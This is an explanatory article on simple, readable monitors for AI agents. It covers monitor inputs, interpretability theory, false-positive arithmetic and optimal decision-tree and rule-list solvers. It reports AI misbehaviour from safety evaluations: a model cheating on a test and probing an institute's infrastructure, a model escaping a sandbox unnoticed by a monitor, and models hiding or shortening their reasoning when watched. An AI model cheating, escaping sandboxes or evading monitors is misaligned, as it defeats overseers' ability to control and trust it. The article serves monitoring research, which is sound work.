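# Simple, readable monitors for opaque AI systems: what they offer and what they cost

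## What is a monitor, and what would make one interpretable?

In AI safety, a monitor is a program that watches another program and raises an alarm when something looks dangerous. The monitored program is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that chooses actions or writes text. Here the policy is a neural network, whose choices depend on millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as a set of reasons. Some monitors only write to a log for people to check later, while others hold an action back until a person or another program approves it.

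A company might give an office assistant built on a large language model access to a shared drive and an email account, so that it works as an agent, editing files and sending messages by itself. When asked to tidy the quarterly accounts and email a summary to the finance director, it nearly always does so correctly. Occasionally, though, it overwrites the only copy of a ledger or attaches the payroll file to an email addressed to someone outside the company. The cause may be a mistake, an instruction that an outsider hid in one of the files, or a goal that the agent picked up in training and that its owners would never endorse. The monitor has to catch the email before it is sent, but it doesn't have to identify the cause.

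In one such failure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it. AISI reports that the model under test kept trying to cheat and eventually wrote code, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing.

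Today, one neural network usually monitors another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already do this during training, evaluation and deployment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one frontier agent reviews the actions and planning text of another, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. If people can't interpret the agent, they can't interpret a monitor of the same kind either. A company could instead use a monitor simple enough to fit on a page. Its staff would then know exactly what the monitor flags, but they would still have to find out whether it catches enough.

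### What a monitor can read

Suppose the agent is about to email the payroll file to a stranger. Its *inputs* are the text it received, including the request and the contents of every file it opened. A planted instruction would show up there. Its *outputs* are what it writes for other people, in this case the body of the email. Its *actions* are the commands it gives to its tools, which have a structured form with a recipient, an attachment and a file path. Most current agents also write out their *reasoning* before they act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it might contain a sentence on why the file should be sent. The *activations* are the thousands of numbers that the network computes internally for each piece of text it processes. They contain the network's working even when the agent writes none of it down, but they have no labels to show what they represent.

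A monitor's performance depends on the evidence it sees. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. A weak monitor watching a strong agent also improves with more computing time, and the paper found that it improves faster if it can read the agent's reasoning. A monitor's score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the monitor saw. OpenAI's safety tests of its GPT-6 Astra model, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, separate these cases. One monitor sees only the inputs and the chain of thought, and OpenAI uses the share of misbehaviour it catches to measure how revealing the written reasoning is.

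The monitors themselves range from a list of forbidden words to a second language model.

| Monitor | How it reaches a verdict | Can a person read the whole rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Searches the text for words or addresses on a list | Yes |
| Rule list or rule set | Applies if-then conditions; in a list the first match decides, in a set any match raises the alarm | Yes, while it is short |
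| Sparse decision tree | Asks a few yes/no questions, each path ending in a verdict | Yes, while it is small |
| Linear probe | Takes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold | The formula, yes; the meaning of its inputs, no |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | Works on activations that another network has re-expressed as features, some of which match nameable concepts | In part |
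| Attention probe | Weighs activations with a small nonlinear classifier that learns which words matter most | No, though it is cheap to run |
| Large language model | Reads a transcript and writes a verdict or a score | No |

### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

A model is inherently interpretable when a person can read and follow its whole decision rule with no added explanation. The usual reference is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin doubts that any single definition will fit every field, but says that designers usually constrain the model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For instance, a designer might require that the risk score never fall when the number of outside recipients rises. For tabular data, the constraint is often sparsity, because people can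 handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. An inherently interpretable model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to what the model computes.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after the opaque model has given its verdict. Rudin objects that if the explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it could replace the model. So it must disagree somewhere, and the person relying on it does not know where. An explanation can also match the model's verdicts while misdescribing how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is a program that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation that uses race might match the program's predictions rather well, even though the program itself does not use race.

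Language-model monitors make this easy to forget, because they are so articulate. Suppose one flags the payroll email and adds that the recipient is outside the company. That sentence is a post hoc explanation. The same network wrote it, and nothing guarantees that the recipient had any bearing on the score. Perhaps the word "payroll" in the file name did the work, in which case the same file will pass tomorrow under the name "staff_q3". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that people are in the same position: they give reasons for what they do, and the reasons can be informative, without revealing how the brain arrived at the decision. A monitor's stated reason can help a reviewer decide where to look first. It is no substitute for the rule. (Rudin goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions rarely need black boxes at all, which is a claim about accuracy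 as well.)

### What counts as simple

Lipton also offers tests for whether a model is transparent, and in practice a model can pass one and fail another. A person can *simulate* a model if they can use its numbers to work through every step from an input to the verdict in reasonable time. A model is *decomposable* if each part, including each input, has a meaning that one could put in plain words. Another of Lipton's tests is whether one can prove that the training procedure settles on a unique answer, but that concerns how a monitor was trained more than what it does.

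Lipton notes that one could judge whether a person can simulate a model by the model's total size or by the length of one calculation, but does not choose between them. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves reaches any verdict in ten yes/no questions, so anybody can check why it flagged a particular email. But to learn which emails it would let through, one has to read all 1,023 questions. For a monitor, total size surely has to count, because the email to worry about is one that nobody has seen yet.

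A monitor can fail the test of meaning even when its arithmetic is easy. A person with a calculator could work through a linear probe on several thousand activations, but learning that activation 2,107 has a weight of 0.03 would not tell them what that activation means. Weights on named inputs can also mislead. Lipton observes that a model may link flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether it also includes indicators for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, one cannot tell whether a negative weight on "recipient outside the company" means that outside mail is safe without knowing what else is in the sum. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature. An unwieldy rule list, for example, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

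In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) argues that the word "interpretable" does mean something, and supports this by asking what people grasp when they understand the simplest models. Räz considers only one kind of understanding, which is knowing what output a finished model gives for every input. An auditor of a monitor wants roughly the same knowledge.

A linear model has the form

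f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ,

where the X's are inputs, the w's are weights and β is a constant. Suppose the email monitor gives 2 points for an outside recipient, 2 for an attachment from a restricted folder and 1 for a message sent at night, and raises the alarm at 3. Each weight means the same thing everywhere, so whoever learns it from one email knows it for all emails. A reader can also spot trouble without running anything. A customer newsletter that goes out at night scores 3 and trips the alarm.

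A decision tree has a different form:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ).

Here the Rᵢ are the regions into which the tree's questions divide all possible inputs, cᵢ is the verdict in region i, and I equals 1 if x lies in the region and 0 if not. A tree for the same job might first check whether the recipient is outside the company. If not, it raises no alarm. If so, it checks whether the attachment comes from a restricted folder, and raises the alarm if it does. The tree has only three leaves, so the reader can list every circumstance that leads to an alarm, and can also see that the tree misses salaries the agent pastes into the body of a message. But a reader can't infer anything about the other branches from knowing one. Räz writes that people grasp a linear model from the bottom up and a tree from the top down. The only functions in both families are constants, so the most readable monitor would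 give the same verdict every time.

His examples are models that predict a quantity, whereas a monitor has to give a yes-or-no verdict, and the threshold makes a linear model somewhat harder to interpret. The same change to an email always moves the score by the same amount, but whether it changes the verdict depends on how close the score already was to the threshold.

Räz uses these cases and two more elaborate ones to identify four things that affect how readable a model is: how many inputs it has, how large it is, how irregular the effect of a single input can be, and how much the inputs interact. Improving one often means worsening another. A generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input, rules out interactions but lets each curve take almost any shape. A small tree is full of interactions but stays readable because each is a simple sequence of yes/no answers. Multivariate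 adaptive regression splines combine linear pieces with tree-like splits, and the criterion for choosing the final model penalises both extra variables and extra splits. There is no theory of how heavily to weigh one penalty against the other, so the instruction to "use the simplest monitor that works" is incomplete.

Räz still rejects Lipton's suggestion that interpretability is ill-defined. He compares it with proof in mathematics, where different theorems call for different methods but it is fairly clear how to check a given proof. Similarly, we can say what a person understands about a particular model, and to what degree. A decision tree gets harder to read as it gains leaves, but there is no exact number at which it stops being small. This view seems right for monitors too, so anyone who calls a monitor interpretable also needs to say how many rules it has and what their inputs stand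 for.

### Two ways of being wrong

A readable monitor may still be inaccurate, and two rates describe its errors. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the ones it misses are called false negatives. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most monitors give each case a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the monitor flags it. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

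To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful emails score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful email scores higher in five of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless email, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

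AUROC is convenient but can badly mislead. A monitor that scores half of all harmful cases above every harmless one and guesses on the other half has an AUROC of 0.75. So does a monitor that scores every harmful case above three quarters of the harmless ones and below the rest. Yet the first can catch half the harmful cases with no false alarms, while the second catches none unless its threshold is low enough to flag a quarter of the harmless cases too.

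Low false positive rates matter so much because harm is rare. Let one case in 10,000 be harmful, and let the monitor have a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds respectable. A million cases then contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The monitor raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 112 is real. In general, if p is the share of harmful cases, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

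dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Over the same million cases, the two rates affect the result very differently:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms (rounded) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Perfect detection barely changes the last column, but cutting false positives a hundredfold gives reviewers a workable set of alarms instead of mostly false ones. This is easy to miss in test results because researchers often test on data in which harmful cases are common. If half the cases were harmful, 99% of the alarms from the monitor in the top row would be correct.

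A monitor's misses are harder to find than its false alarms because they don't appear among the cases it flags. When AISI built a monitor for cheating in its evaluations, its staff revised it several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cheating examples they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI therefore treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. The hand-found examples can include only the kinds of cheating that people noticed.

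A monitor misses some harm, ten cases in the million above, and it also blocks or slows useful work. These two problems should be measured separately. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the 10,089 alarms take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, while 9,999 legitimate emails wait in a queue. A monitor that checks each action before it goes ahead also delays the actions it approves. How to weigh missed harm against lost work depends on the setting, since a late newsletter is a nuisance but nobody can recall a leaked payroll. Readability is worth having if it reduces either problem, by letting a reader find the gap in the rule before it causes a leak or find the clause that keeps holding up newsletters.

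### Why the question presses now

Interpretable monitors would be less urgent if agents kept writing down what they were about to do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December the institute had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

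凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. This finding covers only explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave subjects out in ordinary use.

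In a further experiment, AISI had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all runs. With refusals included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

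Observation seems to change what models write. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how well models can reason without writing their reasoning out, and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve control. The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but they take the results together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

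*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim above all at a full account of how neural networks work, and now puts more of its effort into research that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the fear that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes monitors that inspect activations more urgent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) describes a similar turn to practical problems that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

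AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. If written reasoning reveals less, monitors will have to rely more on actions and activations. A person can readily understand a rule about actions that mentions a recipient or a file path, but can't understand a rule about activations until someone works out what those activations represent.

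## How are the best small trees and rule lists found?

Suppose the company keeps a log of its assistant's past emails. For each email, the log records a reviewer's verdict of harmful or harmless and the answers to a fixed set of yes/no questions, such as whether the recipient was outside the company. A program can use this log to compare far more candidate monitors than a person could by hand. Older programs are fast but can produce a worse tree than the best one possible for the log. Newer ones take longer, but when they finish, they also prove that no tree or list of the same kind would do better on the log.

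### Why greedy growing can miss the best tree

CART, short for classification and regression trees, dates from a 1984 book by Leo Breiman and colleagues and is still the standard method. It picks the question that best separates harmful cases from harmless ones, repeats this within each of the two resulting groups, and never revises an earlier choice. The best question is usually the one that most reduces Gini impurity. For a group with a share p of harmful cases, Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), so it is 0.5 when half the cases are harmful and 0 when the group is pure.

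Now suppose the company requires encryption on all mail to outsiders and forbids it on internal mail, because its scanners can't read encrypted files. The log has 400 emails, 100 of each kind:

| | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside recipient** | harmless | harmful |
| **Inside recipient** | harmful | harmless |

This is the exclusive-or pattern, or XOR: an email is harmful when exactly one of the two answers is yes. Half of the outside emails and half of the inside emails are harmful, so splitting on the recipient leaves the impurity at 0.5, and so does splitting on encryption. The log also shows whether the agent sent each email at night. By chance, it sent 55 emails in each harmful cell at night and 45 in each harmless one. Splitting on the time lowers the impurity to 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, so CART splits on the time first. Among the night emails, splitting on the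 recipient or encryption alone again doesn't lower the impurity. If the tree is limited to two questions in a row, CART gets 45% of the emails wrong. A tree that splits on the recipient and then on encryption gets them all right with four leaves.

Theorists have long used this example. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) notes that a tree with four leaves computes the XOR of two features exactly, yet no impurity-based method has a general guarantee of getting close to the best tree of a given size. On a similar dataset in *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023), the first greedy cut is effectively random, but a tree forced to cut through the midpoint first makes no errors at depth two. Real logs are rarely so contrived, as *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) acknowledges, but it shows that greedy trees can also be needlessly large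 for monotone functions, where changing an answer from no to yes can only move the verdict in one direction.

Greedy methods usually lose only a little accuracy on ordinary data. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites an average gap of one or two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, and up to ten on some datasets. Greedy trees can also be larger, which makes them harder to read. On the Monk 2 test problem, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the greedy algorithm CART grew a tree with 16 leaves, while an optimal solver found one with nine.

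### The score that optimal methods minimise

An optimal method needs a single number by which to rank all candidates. The usual choice is

score = error + λ × size,

where the error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong and λ is a penalty that the designer sets. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, measure the size of a rule list by its number of rules, leaving out the default verdict at the end. For trees, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, count leaves.

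With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. A tree with four leaves and 12% error scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. A tree with eight leaves and 9% error scores 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. Lower scores are better, so the smaller tree is preferred. At λ = 0.0075 the two trees tie, and below that the larger one scores better. The designer has to choose λ, since the data don't determine it. It expresses how many more errors the designer would accept to spare the reader one more leaf.

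The rarity of harm makes this score treacherous for monitors. If 50 of 10,000 logged emails were harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of 0.5%. With λ = 0.01, any rule would add 0.01 to the score and could remove at most 0.005, so the "optimal" rule list is empty. A designer can lower λ or, better, make a missed harm count for more than a false alarm. Lin and colleagues allow for this with a weighted error,

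(FP + ω·FN) / (ω·N⁺ + N⁻),

where FP is the number of false alarms, FN the number of misses, and N⁺ and N⁻ the numbers of harmful and harmless cases. With ω = 199 in this example, harmful and harmless emails carry equal total weight. The silent monitor's error rises to 0.5, while a rule that catches 30 of the 50 harmful emails at the price of 100 false alarms has an error of about 0.205. Their method can also optimise the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is low, which is where most monitors have to operate.

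### Searching for a rule list: CORELS

Angelino and colleagues' program, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS), starts with candidate conditions mined from the data in an earlier step. Each condition is a yes/no question or a combination of a few. CORELS only has to search for which conditions to use and in what order, because each rule's verdict is the majority verdict among the cases it captures. With 100 candidates, there are about nine billion possible five-rule lists.

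CORELS deals with them by branch and bound, a general way to search a huge set without visiting all of it. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. An unfinished list, called a prefix, already settles the verdict on every case that its rules capture, because the first matching rule decides. If it gets some of those cases wrong, no rule further down can correct them. Every list that begins with the prefix must therefore score at least

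b = (share of all cases that the prefix captures and gets wrong) + λ × (rules so far).

Suppose the best list found so far scores 0.16, and CORELS next checks lists that begin "if the email has an attachment, raise the alarm". In a log of 1,000 emails, this rule captures 400, of which 170 are harmless. Those false alarms add 0.17 to the score and the penalty for one rule adds 0.01, so every list that starts this way scores at least 0.18 and can't beat 0.16. With 100 candidate conditions and at most five rules, this one comparison eliminates about 91 million lists.

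The basic procedure is short:

1. Start with a queue that holds only the empty prefix, and with the best list already known, perhaps from a greedy method.
2. Take a prefix from the queue and compute its bound. If the bound is no lower than the best score so far, discard the prefix.
3. Otherwise add a default verdict, compute the full score, and keep the list if it is the new best.
4. Add to the queue every version of the prefix that has one more condition at the end.
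5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

CORELS has other ways to cut the search. Extending a prefix raises its bound by at least λ, so in the example a prefix with a bound of 0.155 is scored but not extended. Two prefixes with the same conditions in a different order capture the same cases, so CORELS extends only the more accurate one. Without this check for reordered prefixes, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size.

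Another bound is useful even to someone who never runs the search. If several emails have identical answers to every question, but reviewers called some harmful and some harmless, any model must get at least the smaller group wrong. The total of these errors is the minimum for any tree, list or neural network that uses the same questions. If that minimum is too high, the designer needs to add a new question.

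Once the queue is empty, CORELS has scored or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best list it found is optimal. In Angelino and colleagues' tests, it generally found that list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes.

Their best-known example uses records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had gathered to examine COMPAS, a commercial risk score. CORELS produced this list for predicting whether someone would be arrested again within two years:

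1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on these records, and anyone can check it for odd cases without running a program. For a woman with three earlier offences, it predicts no re-arrest if she is 19, re-arrest if she is 21, and no re-arrest if she is 24. The list is the best three-line summary of the data, given the candidate conditions. But Angelino and colleagues warn against using such a list to set policy, because it is not a causal model and does not weigh the harm done by false positives and false negatives.

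### Searching for a tree: GOSDT

Trees are harder to search than lists because each question splits the cases into two groups, and each group needs its own best subtree. With only 20 yes/no questions to choose from, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four (quoted in Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*).

Lin and colleagues' program, GOSDT, treats every group of cases as a subproblem and keeps two bounds on its best score. The upper bound is the score of the best subtree found so far, initially a single leaf. The lower bound is a score that no subtree can beat, and it starts as λ for one leaf plus the unavoidable errors on identical cases. Each question splits a group in two, and GOSDT adds the bounds of the two new groups to get the question's own bounds. If one question's lower bound exceeds another's upper bound, GOSDT can drop the first question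 for that group.

The 400-email example can be solved by hand with λ = 0.01. A single leaf misclassifies half of the emails and scores 0.51, which is the initial upper bound. Splitting on the recipient and then on encryption gives four pure groups. This tree makes no errors, so its score is only the penalty of 0.01 for each of its four leaves. The total, 0.04, becomes the new upper bound.

To finish, GOSDT must rule out every other tree. If a tree asks about the time first, the night group scores 0.235 if the tree stops there, because it gets 90 of the 400 emails wrong, and at least 0.02 if it continues, because the group then has at least two leaves. The same holds for the day group. The two groups together score at least 0.04, so no tree that starts with the time can beat the one already found. The same argument works for trees that start with encryption and for the other trees that start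 with the recipient. The lower bound for the whole log is therefore now 0.04, which equals the score of the tree already found, so no better tree exists.

GOSDT identifies a subproblem by the cases in it rather than the questions that led there, so it solves each subproblem only once. For example, asking about the recipient and then encryption leads to the same groups of 100 emails as asking in the opposite order. If a user stops the search early, GOSDT reports the gap between the bounds. If a tree scores 0.16 and the lower bound is 0.15, the best tree can score at most 0.01 lower.

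### How large a problem the solvers can handle

In the worst case, an exact search over k yes/no questions and trees of depth d involves on the order of (2k)ᵈ subproblems. At depth four, that is about 2.6 million for 20 questions and about 26 billion for 200. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) still describes this exponential growth as the limit on the specialised exact methods.

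It is easy to reach two hundred questions, because most solvers accept only yes/no features and so need a separate question for each possible cut of a number, such as more than five recipients or more than six. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) presents ConTree, a solver that avoids this by working on the numbers directly. Moving a cut past one email can reduce the number of errors by at most one. So if cutting at six recipients gives ten more errors than the best tree so far, ConTree can skip every cut that moves ten emails or fewer to the other side.

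ConTree found the best tree of depth four and proved it optimal within four hours on 12 of 16 datasets. The proof often takes much of that time. On a dataset of candidate pulsars, ConTree took about three minutes to find a tree provably within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy, but could not finish the full proof in four hours. It also completes the left side of each split before starting on the right, so an interrupted run may return a lopsided tree. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, spread the search effort more evenly. Their version returns a good tree whenever the user stops it, and still proves optimality given enough time.

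Babbar and colleagues search much faster by giving up on proving that the tree is optimal. Their SPLIT algorithm searches fully near the top of the tree, where a bad question does most harm, and assumes greedy choices further down. A variant called LicketySPLIT tries every possible first question, completes each tree greedily, keeps the best first question, and repeats this in both halves. LicketySPLIT would succeed on the 400 emails, where CART fails, because after the question about the recipient, even a greedy method would choose encryption, which separates the rest perfectly. On a bicycle rental dataset SPLIT took about ten seconds, compared with about a thousand for GOSDT, with negligible loss in performance.

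*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, September 2026) merges cases that have the same verdict and the same answers to the chosen questions into a single weighted record. This leaves the best tree unchanged and makes STreeD, another exact solver, up to 121 times faster. A second version swaps questions in and out as it runs but proves optimality only for the questions under consideration at the time. For deeper trees, *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) reports an approximate method whose computation grows almost linearly with depth, while that of exact solvers rises sharply.

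Deep trees are of little use in a monitor that people must read in full. At depth four or five, with a few dozen well-chosen questions, exact search is often feasible, and where it isn't, approximate methods come close to the best tree, so choosing the questions is harder than finding the tree.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate of optimality covers only the models the solver could choose from. Converting numeric features into yes/no questions can exclude the best tree before the search begins. Lin and colleagues prove this for bucketing, a common shortcut that never places a cut between neighbouring cases with the same label. On a dataset they constructed, the best tree reaches 93.5% training accuracy, but the best tree after bucketing reaches only 92.2%, and three solvers certified that lower figure as optimal. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving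 Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) avoids this problem by supplying every value in the training data as a possible cut, so a certified tree is the best over all splits that test one feature at a time.

The tree shapes a solver allows also affect accuracy. On Monk 1, a companion to the Monk 2 problem, *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) reports 91% accuracy for BinOCT, which considers only complete trees, where every path has the same length. OSDT, the predecessor of GOSDT, allows any shape and reached 100%.

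All these proofs concern the training data. Optimal trees don't seem especially prone to memorising quirks of that data. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) tested that suspicion and rejected it. But this is reassuring only if future cases resemble the log. If the agent starts pasting salaries into the body of its messages, the monitor may miss every one, even though the certificate remains valid. A certificate also doesn't correct the reviewers' labels. If they overlooked a kind of leak, the solver will find the best tree for labels that leave it out.

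Many trees may also score nearly as well as the best one. Heile and colleagues' program, PRAXIS, quickly finds almost all the trees that score within a chosen margin of the best. A company could then pick one that avoids a question its staff distrust, such as whether the agent sent the email at night, and see exactly how much worse it scores on the log than the best tree.

Despite these limits, a certificate helps the designer decide what to try next. A greedy tree may perform badly because of the method, the questions or the size limit. More searching can't improve a certified tree, so the designer can move on to better questions, more data or a larger model.

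### Point scores and curves

Another readable form is the scoring system, a linear model with small whole-number weights, like the email monitor that gave 2, 2 and 1 points and raised the alarm at 3. The reader sees a short table of points and a threshold, and can add up the score mentally. The easy way to make one is to fit ordinary weights and round them, but this can change verdicts. Suppose the fitted weights are 2.4 for an outside recipient, 1.4 for a restricted attachment and 1.4 for a night-time message, with an alarm at 2.6. A restricted file sent internally at night scores 2.8 and raises the alarm. After rounding, it scores 2 against a threshold of 3 and passes. More careful methods search over whole-number weights directly, with a penalty for each condition used.

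An explainable boosting machine is a generalised additive model that builds each feature's curve from many tiny trees using only that feature. It cycles through the features, improving each curve a little at a time. The reader sees a chart for each feature. The chart for the number of recipients might be flat up to ten and then climb steeply, which shows how mass mailings affect the score. To work out a verdict, the reader takes one value from each chart and adds them up, which is easy with five charts but tedious with fifty.

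Neither form can express the encryption rule if it treats each feature separately. Suppose an outside recipient adds a to the score and an inside one adds b, while encryption adds c if present and d if absent. The two harmful kinds of email score a + d and b + c, and the two harmless kinds score a + c and b + d. Each pair sums to a + b + c + d, so no threshold can have both harmful scores above it and both harmless scores below it. Explainable boosting machines can express the rule by adding a term for a pair of features, which the reader sees as a coloured grid. For recipient and encryption, the grid would have the same four cells as the table of emails.

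## How much accuracy do readable models lose on ordinary data?

A certified tree is the best of its kind for the log, but a neural network trained on the same log might still be more accurate. Most of the evidence on the size of this gap comes from ordinary tables, in which each row is a patient, a borrower or a prisoner and each column is a fact about that person. None of these tables records the actions of an AI agent, so the results apply to monitors only to the extent that an agent's log resembles these tables.

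### What Rudin claims

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She writes that when data are structured and the columns are meaningful from the start, complex classifiers such as deep neural networks and random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees) often do no better than simple ones such as logistic regression and rule lists. She assumes that the analyst has prepared the data properly and keeps revising them in light of the results. She accepts that the choice of algorithm makes a real difference for images and speech, where the raw columns are pixels or sound samples.

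Rudin came to this view while working to predict electrical failures in New York City. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading its models, spotting false assumptions about how the data were produced, and correcting the data before the next round. Its most accurate predictors were sparse models built this way.

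This example matters for monitors because a company will revise its monitor many times, and a benchmark that fits each model once to a fixed table can't measure the benefit. But engineers can also improve a neural network by studying its mistakes, and the project did not measure how much that would have helped.

Rudin's comparison with COMPAS shows that a short list of rules can match a long, secret questionnaire, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. On the Florida records, the three-rule list from CORELS had false positive and false negative rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

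In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes, and a team that included her won a prize with an additive model.

She also suspects that the true gaps are smaller than the published ones. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so authors have a reason to tune competing methods badly or leave out datasets on which their own method does poorly. Authors promoting a readable method have the same incentive.

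### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's explanation for all these ties doesn't assume that the world is simple. It relies on the number of good models. In Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crimes, and the statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for data that many different models describe about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a chosen class F that satisfies

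error(f) ≤ error of the best model in F + θ,

where θ is the loss of accuracy that the analyst will tolerate. If the best model gets 12% of the training cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model with an error of up to 13%. PRAXIS, the program that lists near-optimal trees, lists a set of this kind. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

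Suppose that 1% of a large class of complex models are good, and that the simple models are scattered through the class as if drawn at random. The chance that none of m simple models is good is then about 0.99ᵐ, which falls below 1% once m reaches about 460. For a class of 100,000 models, Semenova and colleagues require 526 simple models, because their guarantee also covers the chance of an unlucky sample of data. That number drops to 104 if 5% of the models in the class are good, and rises to 5,156 if only 0.1% are.

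The paper acknowledges that nobody picks simple models at random. The assumption of random sampling stands in for the idea that simple models are spread fairly evenly among complex ones. If the simple models are all clustered far from the good models, the argument gives no guarantee, however large the Rashomon set is. A second version of the argument replaces random sampling with two conditions: every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must never cause a large increase in its error. Analysts can check the first condition for some families of models, but most of the assumptions are hard to verify on real data.

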